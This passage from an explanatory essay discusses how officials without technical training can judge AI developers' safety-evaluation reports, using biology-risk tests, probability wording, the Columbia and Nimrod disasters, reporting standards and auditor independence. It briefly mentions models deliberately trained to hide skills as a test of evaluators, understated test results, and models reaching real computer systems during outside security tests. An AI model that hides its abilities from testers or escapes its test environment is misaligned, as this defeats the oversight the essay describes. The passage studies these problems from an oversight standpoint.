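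Comparisons with people can mislead in the same way. ARC Prize says that humans can solve all of the games, but this doesn't mean they would score 100%, because the score also depends on how many moves a player needs compared with a human baseline. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. A reader who saw only ARC Prize's claim next to Astra's 62.7% would conclude that Astra plays worse than an ordinary person. OpenAI has an interest in the estimate, and Astra's score is for a different set of games, so the estimate doesn't prove that Astra beats the average person in the Standard harness.

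Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* lists what one would need to know about any human baseline, such as whether the people were experts or undergraduates and whether they had enough time. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, while the virology test that Anthropic uses compares models with experts. "Better than humans" could be true on both tests but mean something quite different on each.

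Although ARC-AGI-3 is not a safety test, tests for dangerous abilities also need a harness. The developer benefits from a low score in such a test, whereas it benefits from a high score in a launch announcement. If the official's company had used a harness that discarded the model's reasoning, "did not reach the threshold" could accurately describe the test result even though the product does reach the threshold.

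### Results without an argument

When a report gives some results and then a conclusion, readers tend to assume that the results support it. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) checked whether they do in reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It found that the companies usually didn't explain why their results, which often looked strong, meant that a model was safe.

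| Model | What the company concluded | What it reported | What it left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | It was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats | A high score on one test, and scores as good as experts' or better on three others | Why such scores don't mean that it could already help them |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | It did not yet "consistently or completely" get people through the hardest stages | Six multiple-choice tests | How people score on them, and what score would have changed the conclusion |
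| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 | It was below the level that requires stronger safeguards | Many tests, some with thresholds | What most of the thresholds meant, and which tests decided the matter |

Anthropic also said repeatedly that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4. This was true and sounds reassuring, but Anthropic thought Opus 4 might have dangerous abilities, so a weaker model could still be dangerous.

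Stein-Perlman found similar gaps in the reports on computer security. OpenAI wrote that its models did not succeed well enough at professional-level hacking challenges. One model had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI didn't say what share would have been enough. Stein-Perlman accepted, however, that Google DeepMind's security scores were low enough to support its claim.

Stein-Perlman also gave examples of tests that understated what a model could do. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's security tests with more effort, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's conclusion that its model lacked dangerous hacking abilities turned out to be right, but its tests didn't support it. Stein-Perlman says he picked these cases because they were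 bad, so they don't show how common the problem is.

Readers disagreed with him about how much this matters. One asked who gets to decide what a good evaluation is. Another defended the companies' very high thresholds because the tests don't require a long memory or learning from experience, so a model may do much better on them than in real work. The laboratory trial discussed earlier, in which AI gave novices no significant help with lab work, gives this some support. But the same reader agreed with Stein-Perlman's main request, that Anthropic explain its reasoning. A minister reading the company's report isn't helped by a good argument that appears only in a reader's comment.

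Some later reports are better. In its 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explained how it reached its conclusion on each threshold, which addresses much of the criticism for anyone who reads the full card. Mowshowitz's complaints about OpenAI's and Google's cards suggest that the improvement is uneven.

### Words for probability

Safety conclusions often come in words such as "unlikely" or "low". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, defines the terms it uses, so that "very likely", for instance, means a probability above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers interpret such terms as the IPCC defines them.

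In one study, 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and estimated the probability the writers had meant. Some volunteers saw the probability only in words. Others saw the same words but could open the IPCC's table of definitions. The rest saw a range of numbers next to the word in each sentence. The table below combines the first two groups because neither had numbers in the text.

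| Term | What the IPCC means | Median answer without numbers in the text | Median answer with numbers in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers, the typical reader did not distinguish between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Readers also differed widely, and a quarter put "very likely" below 70%. Being able to look up the definitions helped only slightly. Printing the numbers in the sentence helped more, but 41% of answers were still outside the IPCC's range, compared with 53% without the numbers.

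The figures for the unlikely terms may understate how well readers understand them, because three of the six sentences contained a double negative. One, for example, said it was very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences with the same term, so the awkward wording probably doesn't fully explain the results.

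Other studies support this. Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports that members of the public in Budescu's research took "very likely" to mean a probability of only 62% on average. In a summary for the IPCC, Budescu (2016) describes a larger study in which adding numbers improved understanding in every sample and language. But only 40% of the people who saw the numbers gave answers that matched the definitions, according to Verma, Howgego and Padma. Budescu told them that some people may have let their own opinion of the event influence their answer.

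Readers in these studies took strong probability words to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. If they read claims about AI similarly, their impression will depend on whether a company describes the chance of safety or the chance of danger. The typical Illinois volunteer would take "the model is very likely safe" to mean a 14% chance of danger, and "the model is very unlikely to be dangerous" to mean a 33% chance. Under the IPCC's definitions, both mean less than 10%.

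Patt and Schrag (2003), in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, ran an experiment with science undergraduates and concluded that a fixed scale of words for probability could lead readers to underestimate the chance of severe outcomes. For example, an official reading such a summary could underestimate the chance of an epidemic.

AI developers don't share a scale of likelihood terms like the IPCC's, so an official often has no definition to look up. For example, several companies added biology safeguards in 2025 because they said they "cannot rule out" that their models could help a novice make a weapon. The phrase means that tests didn't settle the question, and it doesn't give a probability. A company could truthfully use it whether it put the chance at 2% or 60%. A reader who took the phrase as legal caution would worry too little if the company's estimate was 60%,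 and one who took it as an admission of danger would worry too much if the estimate was 2%.

The word "low" has the same problem, and it matters more when the stakes are high. If an outbreak would kill a million people, a 10% chance of causing it means 100,000 expected deaths and a 0.1% chance means 1,000, but someone could call either chance low. The period matters too, because a risk of 1% a year adds up to nearly 10% over ten years. When Anthropic called the remaining risk from Mythos 5.1 "low, but still not negligible", a minister could tell that the company was not entirely comfortable, but not whether it meant a chance of one in fifty or one in ten thousand.

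Readers may also disagree about which event the probability refers to. Budescu and colleagues give the example of a "large abrupt" change in ocean currents, which one person may take to mean a bigger change than another does. The phrase "significant help to a novice" is at least as vague.

Shortening a report can remove the limits on its findings. In its summary on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR called the model a "low-risk incremental improvement" for two dangers: automated AI research and models that copy themselves beyond anyone's control. A headline such as "Evaluators find model low-risk" would keep METR's word but drop the comparison with earlier models and the restriction to two dangers. Readers could easily think that METR had cleared the model on biological weapons.

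### The Columbia slide

In January 2003, a piece of foam insulation broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers tried to work out whether it could return safely. They concluded that their analysis didn't show a danger to the flight. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing and Columbia broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

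The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) reproduced a slide from the engineers' briefing, with notes by Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information. The slide was titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". The Board explains that "conservatism" referred to the choice of models for predicting damage to the tiles, which protected the shuttle from heat. But a manager would probably take the title to mean that the tiles were in better condition than the engineers had predicted.

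Just below the title, the engineers noted that a computer program called Crater had overpredicted how far foam would penetrate the tiles' coating, which also sounds reassuring. At the bottom, they gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, "vs 3 cu in for test". The piece they thought had hit Columbia was therefore 640 times as large as those in the tests. (Later analysis put it at 400 times.) Crater's overly pessimistic predictions for small pieces were poor evidence about a piece that size. Similarly, passing a safety test is weak evidence that a model is safe if the test seldom catches dangerous ones.

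Tufte suggested retitling the slide "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models". He also counted five uses of "significant" or "significantly" on it. He thought that in one place the word meant a detectable effect in a largely irrelevant test, and in another it meant enough damage to kill everyone on board. An engineer could work out the difference from the context, but a busy manager might not.

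At 7 a.m. on 24 January, the engineers spent 40 minutes briefing Don McCormack, who ran the room that evaluated problems during the mission. They stressed that they didn't know where the foam had hit and were using Crater far outside its tested range. At 8 a.m., McCormack summarised their work for the senior managers in a three-minute item, without showing the slides.

He told them that there could be significant tile damage, that the analysis did not indicate a burn-through, and that there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the foam's size and where it had hit. He didn't mention how far the foam was outside the range of the tests. Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, asked whether "no burn through" meant no catastrophic damage, and he agreed. She then summed up that there was no danger to the flight and that the only effect might be repairs after landing. The log entry afterwards recorded "no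 safety of flight issue" but didn't mention the uncertainty, and the official minutes left out the foam.

People disagree about how far the slide was to blame. The Board found it easy to see how a senior manager could read it without realising that lives were at risk. It also criticised NASA's habit of using slides instead of technical papers. Tufte (2003), in *Columbia Accident Investigation Board*, agreed that "serious analysis requires serious tools". According to the IEEE Professional Communication Society's *Engineering by PowerPoint*, he objected that a slide holds little information, gives its heading too much weight and breaks an argument into bullet points.

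In a dissent that November, Design Observer (2003) argued that PowerPoint was "probably not a major contributor", because many people at NASA and Boeing had seen the danger and NASA's culture had led others to ignore them. It also quotes Tufte as saying that PowerPoint had not brought the shuttle down, so the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to.

The order of events supports the dissent. Some engineers had wanted the military to photograph the wing, but Ham stopped the request on 22 January, two days before the briefing. CBS News reported that transcripts of the managers' meetings show the managers did not believe foam could do catastrophic damage. At the meeting on 24 January, before anyone discussed the analysis, a colleague mentioned that he had already told the crew there were "no concerns". The engineers' own conclusion was also reassuring, so a clearer slide would still have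 ended with it.

A better slide might therefore not have saved Columbia, but it would have put the number 640 where McCormack was likely to notice and repeat it. Ham asked whether they had seen pieces of this size before. Someone listening by telephone broke in to say they couldn't hear, and the transcript records no answer.

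## What should a summary tell a reader who cannot check the tests?

McCormack had three minutes to pass on the Columbia engineers' findings and had to choose for himself what to repeat. Several groups of AI researchers want to limit such choices by listing what every report of a test should include. An official can still learn something from a summary that follows no such list by working out exactly what its writer is claiming.

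### Matching the claim to the test

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) suggest three steps in *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The reader first decides whether the claim is about something people can measure directly (a "criterion"), such as accuracy in arithmetic, or something abstract (a "construct"), such as intelligence. The reader then states the claim exactly, and finally asks whether the evidence supports it.

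Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with doctorates get only 65% right. They think a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer such questions in those sciences. It doesn't show that the model can reason like a graduate in general, although developers have made such claims.

On the official's page, "did not reach the threshold" could be a claim about the score on the company's test (a criterion) or about the ability to help someone make a weapon (a construct). If the official writes out both claims, they will see that the page supports only the one about the score, although the release depends on the one about ability.

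For the third step, the guide has five questions, each about a different kind of validity.

| Kind of validity | Question in the guide | What the official would need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | Which steps in making a weapon the staff tested |
| Criterion | Do its results agree with an established standard? | Whether models that score low on this test also fail to help people in a laboratory |
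| Construct | Does it measure what it should? | Whether the model lacked the ability or just refused to answer |
| External | Do the results hold in other settings? | Whether an attacker could have more time, skill or better tools than the staff had |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the result? | Whether the ministry would treat the page as clearance for uses that nobody tested |

Salaudeen and colleagues wrote mainly about companies that exaggerate what their models can do, but the company the official is dealing with claims that its model can't do something, so different tests are convincing. A high score on a hard test is impressive, but a low score on one shows little, because the model might still manage the easier things an attacker needs. A low score on a very easy test is much better evidence that the model lacks the ability. The official can therefore ask the company,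 "Is your test easier or harder than what an attacker would have to do?"

### What developers leave out

The official can take the first two steps alone, but the third requires details that only the company has. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) list 28 things, in six groups, for developers to report about chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society.

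| Group | Examples of what the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | Which scores would show that the model lacks the dangerous ability, and whether the developer chose them before the test |
| Construction and scoring | How many questions there were, and who wrote the answers |
| Elicitation | Which safeguards were on, and what the testers did to draw out the model's full ability |
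| Performance | The average or best score, with a margin of error |
| Baseline | How well people did on the same test, and how long they had |
| Interpretation | What result would have changed the conclusion, and whether staff disagreed about it |

A developer earns half a point for meeting the minimum on each item and a full point for a fuller account. All the information has to be in one document, so a developer gets no credit for a human score that appears only in someone else's paper. If a detail would help an attacker, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement instead.

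McCaslin and colleagues warn that STREAM measures only how well a test is reported. A developer could earn full marks by describing a poor test thoroughly, and nobody should use the marks to decide whether a model is safe. The first version also doesn't cover laboratory trials or expert red teaming. Anthropic relied mainly on red teaming when it decided that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, so STREAM would have applied to only part of its evidence.

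*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate the standard and were among the most detailed of their time. At least one report fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria it compared, but none met any of the other seven. No report included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a description of the results that would have proved its conclusion wrong.

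Some of the omissions change how the results look. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggests no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks one answer. When the test's makers required every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts and found that the model beat them on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (On the virology test the experts had taken the harder version, so that comparison is rough.)

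Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, pay more attention to the people who run a test. They want every report to cover six things:

1. who the auditors are, including their expertise and background
2. what they evaluated, and what would make the result out of date
3. how they evaluated it
4. what access, time and money they had
5. who chose them and who paid them
6. who reviewed their work, and how readers can send corrections.

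The auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on each item, giving 0 for nothing, 1 for a little and 2 for a thorough account. The average score across all nine items was 0.86. Limitations scored highest (1.30), though reports typically discussed them in general terms. Among the six kinds of information, scores were highest for what the auditors had tested (1.25) and how (1.15), and much lower for access and resources (0.35) and for selection and payment (0.15). Only three reports covered selection and payment at all, mostly for people hired for human comparisons. None of the 20 specified when its results would stop being valid.

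This is almost the reverse of what the official needs. A lay reader can do little with a description of the method but can easily understand that the auditors had four days and that the developer paid them. Practice has since improved in places. METR's summary on Opus 5.5 stated how long METR had access, that it was not paid, and what part Anthropic played in the editing. Staufer and colleagues also interviewed ten experts, who said that report writers assume a technical audience. Policymakers, who lack time and training, often read the reports only at a high level.

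Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a website with a separate view for readers who cannot check the tests. It collects published results from many sources. For each result, it shows whether someone else could rerun the test, how completely the test's makers documented it, who reported the score, and whether the score is comparable with others. When settings are missing, researchers can see them listed by name, while policymakers read "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." A short note on each benchmark explains what it measures, its main caveat and whom it is for.

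The researchers based these views partly on interviews with technical and policy staff. (They give the number as 12 in some places and 10 in others.) All the policy interviewees wanted clear takeaways because policymakers have little time to piece together technical details.

By June 2026, the site held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to rerun the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. When the site could compare different organisations' results for the same measurement, they differed by more than its 5% limit in just over half of the comparisons. GPT-5's scores on one mathematics test, for instance, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

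Ghosh and colleagues also report that the typical benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation, but this figure is less reliable. The site takes most of its documentation data from a collection of benchmark descriptions that covered only 211 of the site's 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% for documentation and the rest scored 11%. The low figure may therefore mostly reflect gaps in the collection rather than poor documentation by the benchmarks' makers.

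The policy view can mislead too. The EvalEval Coalition, the group behind the site, describes completeness in its guide *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* as whether anyone evaluated the relevant risk areas at all. In the paper, completeness means how much of a given benchmark's documentation is available. An official who followed the guide could see a high completeness score for one biology test and conclude that somebody had tested the model for every serious danger. The guide's other advice is sounder, including that a missing result is not evidence of safety and that a category with no independent tests needs corroboration.

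None of the three papers tests its proposal on real decisions. McCaslin and colleagues had five people score two reports with a draft of STREAM, then used the results to make the scoring more consistent. Staufer and colleagues refined their template through interviews. Ghosh and colleagues showed the website to interviewees, one of whom called the time it saved "huge", but the researchers had found these people through their own networks. To learn whether a better report leads to better decisions, someone would have to give officials different versions of a report on the same model, some good and some misleading, and compare their decisions.

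### The official's page, rewritten

Even so, the lists are a good guide to what the official's page lacks. A better page might read as follows (every detail is invented).

> We think this model would give little help with a biological weapon to someone who has no laboratory training. We chose that standard ourselves, and we did not test how much the model would help a trained virologist. Four virologists and two engineers spent four months trying to get dangerous help from the model with its safeguards off. We decided beforehand to hold back the release if the model scored 50% or more on our test. It scored 38%, give or take 5 points, while practising virologists scored 55%. To find out how often our testers miss something, we trained ten copies of the model to hide skills in harmless laboratory work, and the testers found the hidden skills in nine. With only ten copies, the true rate could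 be as low as 55%, and skills that we did not plant may be harder to find. We did not test photographs of experiments, or projects that take longer than a day. One of our six testers thinks we should test photographs before release. A university virologist, whom we paid, spent two days reading a random tenth of the transcripts and agreed with our marking. Neither she nor anyone else outside the company has tested this model. These results apply to the version of 3 September, until we retrain it or give it new tools.

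The third paragraph gives the sensitivity that was missing from the original. In the earlier example, 20% of such models were dangerous and 95% of the safe ones passed. The chance that this model is dangerous is then 2.6% if the sensitivity is 90%, and 10.6% if it is 55%. The official reached the same 10.6% when virologists and interns seemed equally likely to have run the test. The company was right to include the lower sensitivity, because an official who noticed only "nine out of ten" would be too confident.

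The official can also use several lines of the summary without doing any arithmetic. If the release would let users upload photographs, the company hasn't tested the product it wants to sell. The government virologist could telephone the dissenting tester. Nobody outside the company has tested the model, so the official can ask for an outside test next.

A reader who can't judge the tests benefits when a company makes statements that other people can check. The company could still lie about any of this, but someone could use payroll records to disprove "four virologists spent four months", while "did not reach the threshold" would be hard to disprove.

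### Labels for the quality of evidence

Medicine has tried to summarise the quality of evidence in a word or two. An international group of researchers began developing the GRADE rating system in 2000, and the World Health Organization and many other bodies now use it. Reviewers rate the evidence on a medical question as high, moderate, low or very low quality. "High" means they are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, and "very low" means they have very little confidence in it. Evidence from randomised trials normally starts as high and evidence from observational studies as low. Reviewers can raise a rating, for instance when an effect is very large, or lower it for any of five reasons.

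| Reason to lower the rating | Example in medicine | Similar problem with an AI test |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Patients knew which treatment they were getting | The company wrote, ran and marked the test |
| Inconsistency | Trials of the same drug disagree | Written tests suggest danger but a laboratory trial doesn't |
| Indirectness | The patients in the trial were younger than those who will take the drug | Testers asked about virology because nobody could let them make a weapon |
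| Imprecision | Few people took part | The company planted hidden skills in only ten copies |
| Publication bias | Companies left disappointing trials unpublished | The company chose which tests to report |

GRADE also separates the quality of the evidence from the strength of a recommendation. Its developers give the example of a patient on the blood thinner warfarin who has bleeding in the brain. There is only low-quality evidence that reversing the drug's effect limits the bleeding, but they would still strongly recommend reversing it because the patient may die. A ministry could likewise rate a company's evidence as low-quality and then decide separately what to do about the model.

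AI testing has no equivalent of GRADE. Such a system would need trained reviewers who don't work for the developer, and they would sometimes disagree, as GRADE's reviewers do. They would have fewer studies than medical reviewers usually have, since only one company may have tested a new model.

Claudia Schneider and colleagues tested how labels rating the quality of evidence affect the public. In two experiments published in 2021, 2,140 Americans saw a graphic about how well eye protection reduces the spread of COVID-19. People told that the evidence was low quality trusted it less than people who saw no label, and thought eye protection less effective. Those told that it was high quality responded much like people who saw no label, so readers seemed to assume that evidence was good unless told otherwise.

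In 2022, the same group published three more experiments, with 6,489 people in total. Labeling the information as low quality again reduced trust and also made people use it less in their decisions. Calling the quality "uncertain" had a similar effect. Adding a reason for the label made no difference.

The participants were members of the public and the effects in the first experiments were small, so officials might respond differently. But if they respond the same way, they will trust a company that says nothing about the quality of its evidence as much as one with excellent evidence, and more than a company that admits a weakness. That is a good argument for making such labels compulsory. The finding about reasons is less encouraging for the rewritten page, because it suggests readers may react to the word "low" and pay little attention to the explanation.

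In experiments with 5,780 people, published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that telling readers a figure was uncertain reduced trust only slightly, and that most of the loss came from describing the uncertainty in words. A company worried about losing trust may therefore lose less by writing "give or take 5 points" than "there is some uncertainty about the score".

### What a safety case lets a lay reader see

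Unlike a label, which gives a verdict on the evidence, a safety case shows how the evidence is supposed to lead to the conclusion. Its writer divides a main claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each, and explains why that evidence is enough. British offshore oil operators have had to write safety cases since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. McCaslin and colleagues consider AI safety cases an excellent example of connecting evidence to a conclusion, though much more detailed than a model report needs to be.

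The official's company might include these steps in its safety case.

| Part | What the company might write | What a lay reader can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Public release will not significantly raise the risk of a biological attack | Is this the question the ministry has to decide? |
| First supporting claim | A novice could not complete the laboratory work with the model's help | What about people who aren't novices? |
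| Argument | Novices lack hand skills, and written advice cannot teach them | Can the model also watch a video of someone working? |
| Evidence | A laboratory trial in which AI gave novices no significant help | Was it this model, and who ran the trial? |
| Second supporting claim | A filter blocks most dangerous requests | How many get through? |
| Assumption | Nobody will steal the model and remove the filter | Who has checked the company's security? |

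An official can follow most of the structure without knowing any biology. Ordinary careful reading, of the kind lawyers do for a living, is enough to notice that a claim has no evidence under it, that the conclusion is broader than the reasons for it, or that two supposedly separate reasons depend on the same assumption. The official would still have to ask a specialist whether the trial was large enough and whether hand skills are the main obstacle.

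A safety case can also look complete when nobody has thought through the risks. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the *Nimrod Review* (2009), called it "a lamentable job from start to finish".

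Haddon-Cave found that those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for more than 30 years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but presented the work as finished and didn't tell its customer how much remained. QinetiQ approved the work without reading BAE's reports. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

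An official who checked only that the expected parts were there would have found claims, evidence and an independent adviser's approval. But someone with no engineering training could have asked how many hazards were still open, or which reports the adviser had read. So the rewritten page states that the outside virologist read a tenth of the transcripts in two days, not just that she "reviewed" the work.

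Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases" and making them short, accessible and easy to understand. A developer that had to write a risk case would begin with the ways its model might cause an outbreak and explain what it had done about each. A minister would find a case in that order easier to question.

### Whether explaining the work distorts it

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks that demands of this kind do harm even when everyone is honest. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, he argues that experts often act on reasons that outsiders can't understand without years of training. If experts must justify everything to outsiders, they can either make up reasons the public will accept or limit themselves to work they can justify publicly. Nguyen worries more about the second, because experts then stop using part of their skill.

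He accepts that transparency exposes bias and corruption. But he thinks the way it does this also weakens expertise, so a society can't have all the benefits of both transparency and expertise.

Testing an AI model for biological dangers depends heavily on such skill. A virologist might find a model's answers worrying because they remind her of how good laboratory workers think, but be unable to explain this to a minister. If her team has to report a score, a margin of error and a limit chosen in advance, she may spend the final month adding questions to the benchmark instead of following her hunch. That would make the company's report clearer but its test worse. Ghosh and colleagues recognise the related danger that developers will present complete documentation as proof of a rigorous evaluation.

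The Nimrod case partly supports Nguyen, because people put their effort into producing a document instead of looking for hazards. But the missing work there was simple enough to explain. Many hazards were still open, and a customer who insisted on seeing the hazard list would have found that out.

Nguyen's criticism of transparency develops one that the philosopher Onora O'Neill made in her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, but her work also suggests an answer to him. O'Neill distinguishes disclosing information from communicating it. A company discloses two hundred pages of virology data by putting them on a website, even if nobody can understand them. To communicate with the official, it has to provide something the official can follow and assess. O'Neill thinks people need enough of this to judge whether someone is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand, so that they can trust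 only those who deserve it.

On this view, the virologist can explain her hunch to the government virologist, who has the training to understand it, and doesn't have to justify it to the minister. The minister needs to know how long she worked, who paid her, what she didn't test and whether a colleague disagreed. Those facts describe the circumstances of her work, and reporting them gives her little reason to change how she does it. Much of the rewritten page consists of such facts, as do the parts of an audit card that developers most often leave out.

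This answers much of Nguyen's objection, but not all of it. The circumstances can also become targets. If four months of testing impresses ministries, companies will report four months, even if their testers did little in the last three. Setting limits in advance still pushes a company's testers towards what they can count, but a company that didn't do so could move its limits after seeing the result.

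Someone also has to choose which gaps the summary lists. The company could appear frank by listing photographs and long projects but leave out the weakness its own virologists worry about most, and the official would have no way of noticing the omission.

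## Can outside evaluators check on the reader's behalf?

An outside evaluator, meaning a body other than the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's evidence, might notice such an omission. Suppose the official asks for an outside test, and a non-profit laboratory spends six weeks testing the model and agrees with the company. The official knows no more virology than before, but now has to judge whether the laboratory is competent and independent and saw enough, instead of whether the model would give little help with a weapon.

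A lawyer can check much of that by reading the contract between the laboratory and the company, which should show who paid, who could edit the report and how long the testers had. The official still has to trust someone else's judgment of the laboratory's skill.

If the ministry asks an accreditation body to vouch for the laboratory, someone has to vouch for the accreditation body, and so on. Hardwig accepted chains like this if they end with a person who has the evidence. Checking can also get easier at each step. The accreditation body could test the laboratory by giving it models with hidden skills and counting how many of those skills it finds. The official could then judge the accreditation body by asking how many laboratories have failed its test.

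Evaluators can also check one another. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants them to share their results so that they can do this, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that models had reached real computer systems during outside security tests. Irregular, a company that runs such tests, traced its customers' disclosures to the same problem in one test scenario. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that every test should leave a record of its setup, so that an evaluator who later finds a fault can tell customers whether it affected their results. An official could require such a record without understanding it.

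### The rules in December 2026

Developers in the United States can mostly still choose whether to give outside evaluators access. On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 creates "independent verification organizations", auditors that a state agency has designated as experts in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). On 18 November, a panel appointed by Newsom recommended compulsory independent testing at every stage of a model's development and use, Random Lengths News reported.

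The federal measures are a voluntary agreement and a bill. President Trump and six companies signed the agreement in September, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The bill is the FRONTIER Act, from Democratic Representative Lori Trahan and Republican Representative Jay Obernolte. It would place outside evaluators inside leading AI companies and has OpenAI's support, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

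| Measure | Status | What it provides | What a lay reader could learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Law, with criteria for IVOs due by 1 January 2028 | The state designates IVOs, but no developer has to hire one | The state has considered this evaluator's expertise and conflicts of interest |
| AB 1405 | Law, with the register due by 1 January 2029 | From then on, only registered auditors may sell or carry out certain audits, and they must follow rules on independence | The auditor is on the register |
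| California panel | Recommendations | Compulsory testing by licensed auditors, whom the state might assign | A licensed auditor has tested the model, and the company may not have chosen it |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Each company works with an external auditor and has an independent board committee | The company says that it has an auditor |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Outside evaluators work inside the companies | The evaluators saw some of the company's work from within |

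Newsom has ordered state agencies to speed up work on both California laws. Even when that work is done, an auditor's listing on the register will mainly show that the auditor supplied information and paid a fee, so a minister shouldn't treat it as proof of skill.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the Trump administration met the companies that had signed the accord. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Some auditors may therefore start work before the company has settled the standards they are supposed to check. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method. Two companies could both truthfully say that an auditor had approved their safeguards,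 even if one audit took three months and the other three days.

### Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays

Rif Saurous, who works for METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, CalMatters reported. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the state legislator behind AB 1405, says evaluators have told her they have to be careful because they want the companies to let them back in. She wonders what they avoid saying.

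Refusing payment removes only some of this pressure. METR took no payment for its work on Claude Opus 5.5. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, an auditing organisation, refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives, and that it audited Google DeepMind without compensation. But a company that dislikes an unpaid evaluator's report can still decline to invite that evaluator again. SB 813 lets an IVO charge the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. This rule stops a company from paying for a pass, but an IVO that fails a client's model may still lose the client.

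A company can also use the terms of an assessment to influence it. In November, OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its internal models and safeguards. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the assessment team and choose which employees they speak to. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine may be inclined to find fault, but it took several of the terms it reports from the announcements.

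In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to use evaluators who have full editorial control over their reports, and to give several groups the same access as the company's own safety staff. Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, which Anthropic also supports. Having the state assign auditors, as the California panel suggested, would deal more directly with evaluators' fear of not being invited back.

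Some critics also object that evaluators and developers hire from the same small group of people. Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI Capabilities* describes the two groups' staff and culture as intertwined. A commenter on Gabriel Alfour's essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* replied that expertise is rare and that financial regulators have the same problem. The commenter thought it fairer to criticise particular decisions, and found evaluators' fear of losing access a much better objection. An official can at least ask evaluators about particular decisions, for example, "What did the company ask you to change in your report?"

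### The comparison with credit ratings

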